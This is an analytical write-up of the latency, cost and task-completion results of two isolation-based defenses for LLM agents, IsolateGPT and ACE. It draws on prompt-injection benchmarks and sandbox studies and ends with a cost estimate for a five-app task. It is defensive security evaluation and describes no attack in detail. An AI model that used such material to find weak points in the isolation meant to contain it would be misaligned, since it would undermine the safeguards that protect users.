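| Test set | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Ratio | Share of added time in the hub | Share in the spokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 1.10 | 85% | 7% |
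| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 1.22 | 50% | 44% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 2.16 | 17% | 80% |
| Collaborating apps | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 1.99 | 29% | 68% |

In the first set, the assistant pulls structured data out of an email with its apps switched off. In the second, it types a given string with a typewriter app. In the third, it does the same with 26 apps, one for each letter, and no query needs more than 13 of them. In the fourth, it answers questions about a small database and has to pass results from one app to the next.

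Planning and memory lookups account for nearly all the extra time. When a request uses no apps, almost all of the added time is the hub's work before it passes the request on. When a request uses several apps, most of the delay comes from the spokes, because each spoke's model plans its own part of the job.

The delay therefore grows with the number of apps.

| Test set | Apps needed | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Ratio |
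|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several apps | Fewer than 3 | 2 | 13.1 s | 19.6 s | 1.49 |
| Several apps | 3–5 | 8 | 22.3 s | 41.6 s | 1.87 |
| Several apps | 6–10 | 8 | 35.7 s | 85.1 s | 2.38 |
| Several apps | 10–13 | 2 | 58.0 s | 126.7 s | 2.18 |
| Collaborating apps | Fewer than 3 | 14 | 21.3 s | 43.9 s | 2.07 |
| Collaborating apps | 3–5 | 7 | 31.7 s | 60.0 s | 1.89 |

The added time rises from about 6 seconds to 69, but the ratio levels off at a little over 2 because VanillaGPT also slows down as it calls more apps. Two of these groups contain only two queries, so their averages are rough.

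The apps themselves ran in a few milliseconds. A real flight search might take several seconds, which would add the same time to both systems. The ratio of their times would then be closer to 1, but the user would still wait the same number of extra seconds.

### The 30% headline

Wu and colleagues summarize these results as an overhead under 30% for 75.73% of queries (78 of 103). This share depends heavily on the mix of queries. The test set included 62 queries that used one app or none, and those sets were only 10% and 22% slower on average. Someone who mostly asks an assistant to combine apps should expect to wait about twice as long. IsolateGPT took 56% more time than VanillaGPT in total across all 103 queries.

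The headline result is slightly puzzling even with this mix. At least 16 of the 78 fast queries must have used several apps, yet every group of multi-app queries was at least 49% slower on average. Individual times may have varied a lot, since they depend on how busy OpenAI's servers are. Or Wu and colleagues may have compared the two systems' overall distributions of times instead of comparing each query's times on the two systems.

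They also give overheads of 1.24× at the 90th percentile and 1.80× at the 95th. These figures make sense only as added time, because a quarter of the queries were more than 30% slower, and a total-time ratio of 1.24 would make the 90th-percentile query only 24% slower. The queries at these two percentiles therefore took about 2.24 and 2.80 times as long as on VanillaGPT.

The timings also exclude the time users would spend reading permission dialogs, because the test setup granted every permission automatically. But Wu and colleagues started every spoke with no stored data, a disadvantage that regular use would reduce.

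IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as VanillaGPT, but cost was measured on only 10% of the queries. The IsolateGPT paper doesn't identify those queries, so it's unclear whether the sample leans toward cheap ones. It also doesn't give a price per query, but the instructions for reproducing the results warn that running all four test sets would cost hundreds of dollars. If that covers both systems, it comes to a dollar or more per query.

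### Where IsolateGPT could save time

Wu and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up the system:

- Keep spokes running between requests, so that they start only once and already hold some of the data they need.
- Run planning and memory lookups in parallel.
- Have the hub check frequently used apps first, or match requests against a prepared template for each app.
- Show each spoke only the outside functions its app is likely to need, as declared by the app's developer.

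The last of these probably has the most potential, because planning in the spokes accounts for about 74% of the added time with several apps and 67% with collaborating apps. Planning in the hub accounts for only 6% and 9%. A shorter list needn't make fingerprinting easier if the developer fixes it in advance, because it is then the same for every user.

Faster models would help, but they would also speed up VanillaGPT, so the ratio between the two systems' running times might not change. Price cuts have lowered the cost of running these systems more than any redesign could. Wu and colleagues estimate that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 they tested. At that price, IsolateGPT would cost less than a sixth of what VanillaGPT cost them.

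### Whether the tasks still get done

IsolateGPT got the same or nearly the same scores as VanillaGPT on every test that involved apps. Both completed all the typing tasks. Both gave the right final answer to 95% of the database questions and followed the expected steps in 76%. On the email task, which is scored by how similar the answer is to a reference text, their scores differed by 0.01.

The two systems made slightly different mistakes on the database questions. VanillaGPT more often called an app it didn't need, and IsolateGPT more often skipped one the test expected. These mistakes didn't cause any wrong answers. Each system got one question wrong because the model couldn't parse a correct reply from an app.

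Both systems got perfect scores on the typing tasks, which check that the assistant calls the right apps in the right order. This is reasonable evidence that splitting an assistant into spokes doesn't break simple cooperation between apps, but the tests can't show much more. The tasks were too easy to separate the two systems, and with only 20 queries, a system with a true failure rate as high as 14% could still get a perfect score by luck.

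The database questions are harder because each step depends on earlier results. But the apps mostly exchange short values, such as user IDs and locations, which are the easiest to pass through a hub. No test requires one app to act on a long message from another, or includes a user who refuses a request.

### ACE's completion rates

Li and colleagues first measured completed tasks on InjecAgent. They counted a task as complete if ACE matched the expected app and ran it without an error. In the 2025 version of their paper, the best pair of models completed 75.2% of tasks, with GPT-4o writing the abstract plan and o3-mini matching the apps. ACE matched the expected app in 82.1% of tasks and ran it without an error in 91.7% of those. When one model did both jobs, completion ranged from 47.2% to 67.8%.

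The figures in the 2026 version are quite different.

| Models | Matched, 2025 | Ran, 2025 | Completed, 2025 | Matched, 2026 | Ran, 2026 | Completed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

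GPT-4o gained 36 points between the two versions, while Claude and Qwen lost 6 and 8. Li and colleagues don't explain the changes. The newer version of ACE gives the abstract planner some background about its environment, which may have helped GPT-4o. Changes this large mean the rates depend on the prompts and models as well as the design.

The 75.2% and 85.3% don't show that ACE fails more often than IsolateGPT, which scored 95%. Wu and colleagues used InjecAgent only to test security, so IsolateGPT has no completion rate on it. IsolateGPT's score also depends on whether the answer is right, whereas ACE's doesn't. ACE's score of at least 86% on Agent Security Bench doesn't depend on a right answer either, because running either of two suitable apps counts as success.

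### The two systems on the same tests

The 2026 version allows a fairer comparison because Li and colleagues also ran ACE on three of LangChain's test sets. It includes ACE's running time and cost, which the 2025 version lacks. Each cell below shows correct final results and the average time and cost per query.

| Test set | IsolateGPT, GPT-4 (June 2023) | ACE, GPT-4o | ACE, GPT-4.1 | ACE, GPT-4o and o3-mini |
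|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with one app | 100%, 39.2 s | 100%, 10.8 s, $0.01 | 95%, 11.7 s, $0.01 | 100%, 20.1 s, $0.01 |
| Typing with 26 apps | 100%, 65.3 s | 80%, 20.0 s, $0.55 | 80%, 21.0 s, $0.27 | 80%, 48.0 s, $0.49 |
| Database questions | 95%, 49.3 s | 81%, 15.7 s, $0.19 | 86%, 14.7 s, $0.10 | 67%, 28.2 s, $0.11 |

ACE completed fewer tasks than IsolateGPT on the two harder sets, even though it used newer models and the researchers helped its planner by writing its background information from each test's own description. With 20 or 21 queries per set, the gap on the database questions is only two to six answers, but one would expect a planner that can't see the installed apps to do worse.

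The pair of models that did best on InjecAgent did worst on the database questions, probably because InjecAgent's requests need only one app, while the database questions need a correct chain of several apps.

ACE averaged 20.95 seconds on the 26-app set, about three times as fast as IsolateGPT's 65.3 seconds. Li and colleagues instead compare ACE's average with 126.65 seconds, which is IsolateGPT's average for the two longest queries and would make ACE six times as fast. Some of ACE's advantage comes from its newer models. Li and colleagues didn't time an unprotected assistant on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, so the delay that ACE itself adds is unknown.

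ACE's abstract planning always takes two model calls, so its cost hardly changes with the task. Matching can take one call for every pair of placeholder and installed app, so 13 placeholders and 26 apps could need 338 calls, though the embedding filter removes some of them. ACE makes these calls in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. This is why the typing task cost at least 27 times as much with 26 apps as with one. Running the plan took 3 to 6 seconds, mostly to create containers and pass messages. Matching alone took 11 to 39 seconds with o3-mini, because reasoning models write a lot of text before they answer.

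### Measurements with newer models

Neither group has published timings for its system with 2026 models. But other researchers have measured the main parts of an isolated design, and their results suggest that keeping programs apart adds little overhead, while extra model calls add a lot.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare setup that runs each AI assistant in gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts a container's requests to the operating system. This added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. *Airlock* (2026) reports a larger effect from its sandbox, which raised local work time from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. Total task time rose only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls made up over 70% of it.

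Starting a sandbox can take longer than running it. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total task time, about as much as the model's reasoning. ACE starts containers for each plan. Reusing them could save time, but it could also carry data over from one request to the next.

*SPIDES* (2026) tests a defense for assistants that use a web browser, in which a separate model reads untrusted pages. The defense a little more than doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42 at September 2026 prices, depending on the main model. Wu and colleagues found a similar increase with a much older model, to 1.85 times the cost without a defense. The *SPIDES* estimates may be too high, since the logs didn't separate out cached input, which providers usually sell at a discount.

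Delay varies far more between designs. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that CaMeL and another isolation system took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended assistant. Using fewer tokens doesn't always make a defense faster. Shi and colleagues found that Tool-Guard used less than half as many tokens as a defense called Progent but took longer to run.

### A budget for a five-app task

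Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a visit to a client. The assistant has to look up the client in the contacts app, check the calendar, find a train, fetch a file from the cloud drive and send an email. It calls each of the five apps once.

*Agent Capsules* (2026) divides the price of a model call into input tokens, output tokens and a fixed delay. The input is the part that grows, because each call sends the model its instructions and the earlier results again. The estimate below uses these assumptions:

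- The user has 20 apps installed. Their descriptions and the system's instructions take up 3,000 tokens, each app's result adds 500, and each model call produces 150.
- Input costs $2.50 per million tokens and output $10 per million.
- A model call takes 2 seconds and an app takes 1 second.
- IsolateGPT takes 1.89 times the model time of an ordinary assistant, as it did with three to five collaborating apps, and costs 1.85 times as much.
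- ACE takes 15 to 21 seconds to plan the task and run the containers, as it did with GPT-4.1. Each of its two planning calls reads 2,000 tokens and writes 600, and each matching call reads 1,000 and writes 300.
- The ordinary assistant and IsolateGPT complete 95% of tasks and ACE completes 86%, as on the database questions.
- A permission prompt takes the user 5 seconds, and doing a failed task by hand takes 5 minutes.

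The ordinary assistant makes six model calls, one for each of the five apps and one to write the answer. Together they use 3,000 + 3,500 + … + 5,500 = 25,500 input tokens and 900 output tokens, which cost about $0.07. IsolateGPT costs $0.13.

ACE's two planning calls together cost about $0.02, and each matching call costs about half a cent. The total is $0.13 if the filter leaves four candidates for each of the five placeholders (20 matching calls) and $0.57 if it removes nothing (100 matching calls).

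IsolateGPT shows the user about 14 permission prompts if every permission is one-time. The app leading the task needs three for each of the other four apps, and the user also has to approve sharing stored details and sending the email.

| | Ordinary assistant | IsolateGPT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and containers | 12 s | 23 s | 15–21 s |
| Apps | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Permission prompts | None | 70 s | None |
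| Redoing failed tasks by hand, on average | 15 s | 15 s | 43 s |
| Total | 32 s | 113 s | 63–69 s |
| Model cost | $0.07 | $0.13 | $0.13–0.57 |

In both secure designs, the user's time adds more delay than the computer's. IsolateGPT's extra model calls add only 11 seconds, but its prompts add 70. If the user gave each pair of apps one permission for the session, IsolateGPT would need only six prompts and the total would fall to 73 seconds, close to ACE's, but the user would also check much less.

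ACE's total depends mostly on how much trouble a failure causes. If the user could do the task by hand in one minute, the total would be about 30 to 35 seconds. But retrying may not help, since the planner may well invent the same unsuitable placeholder again.
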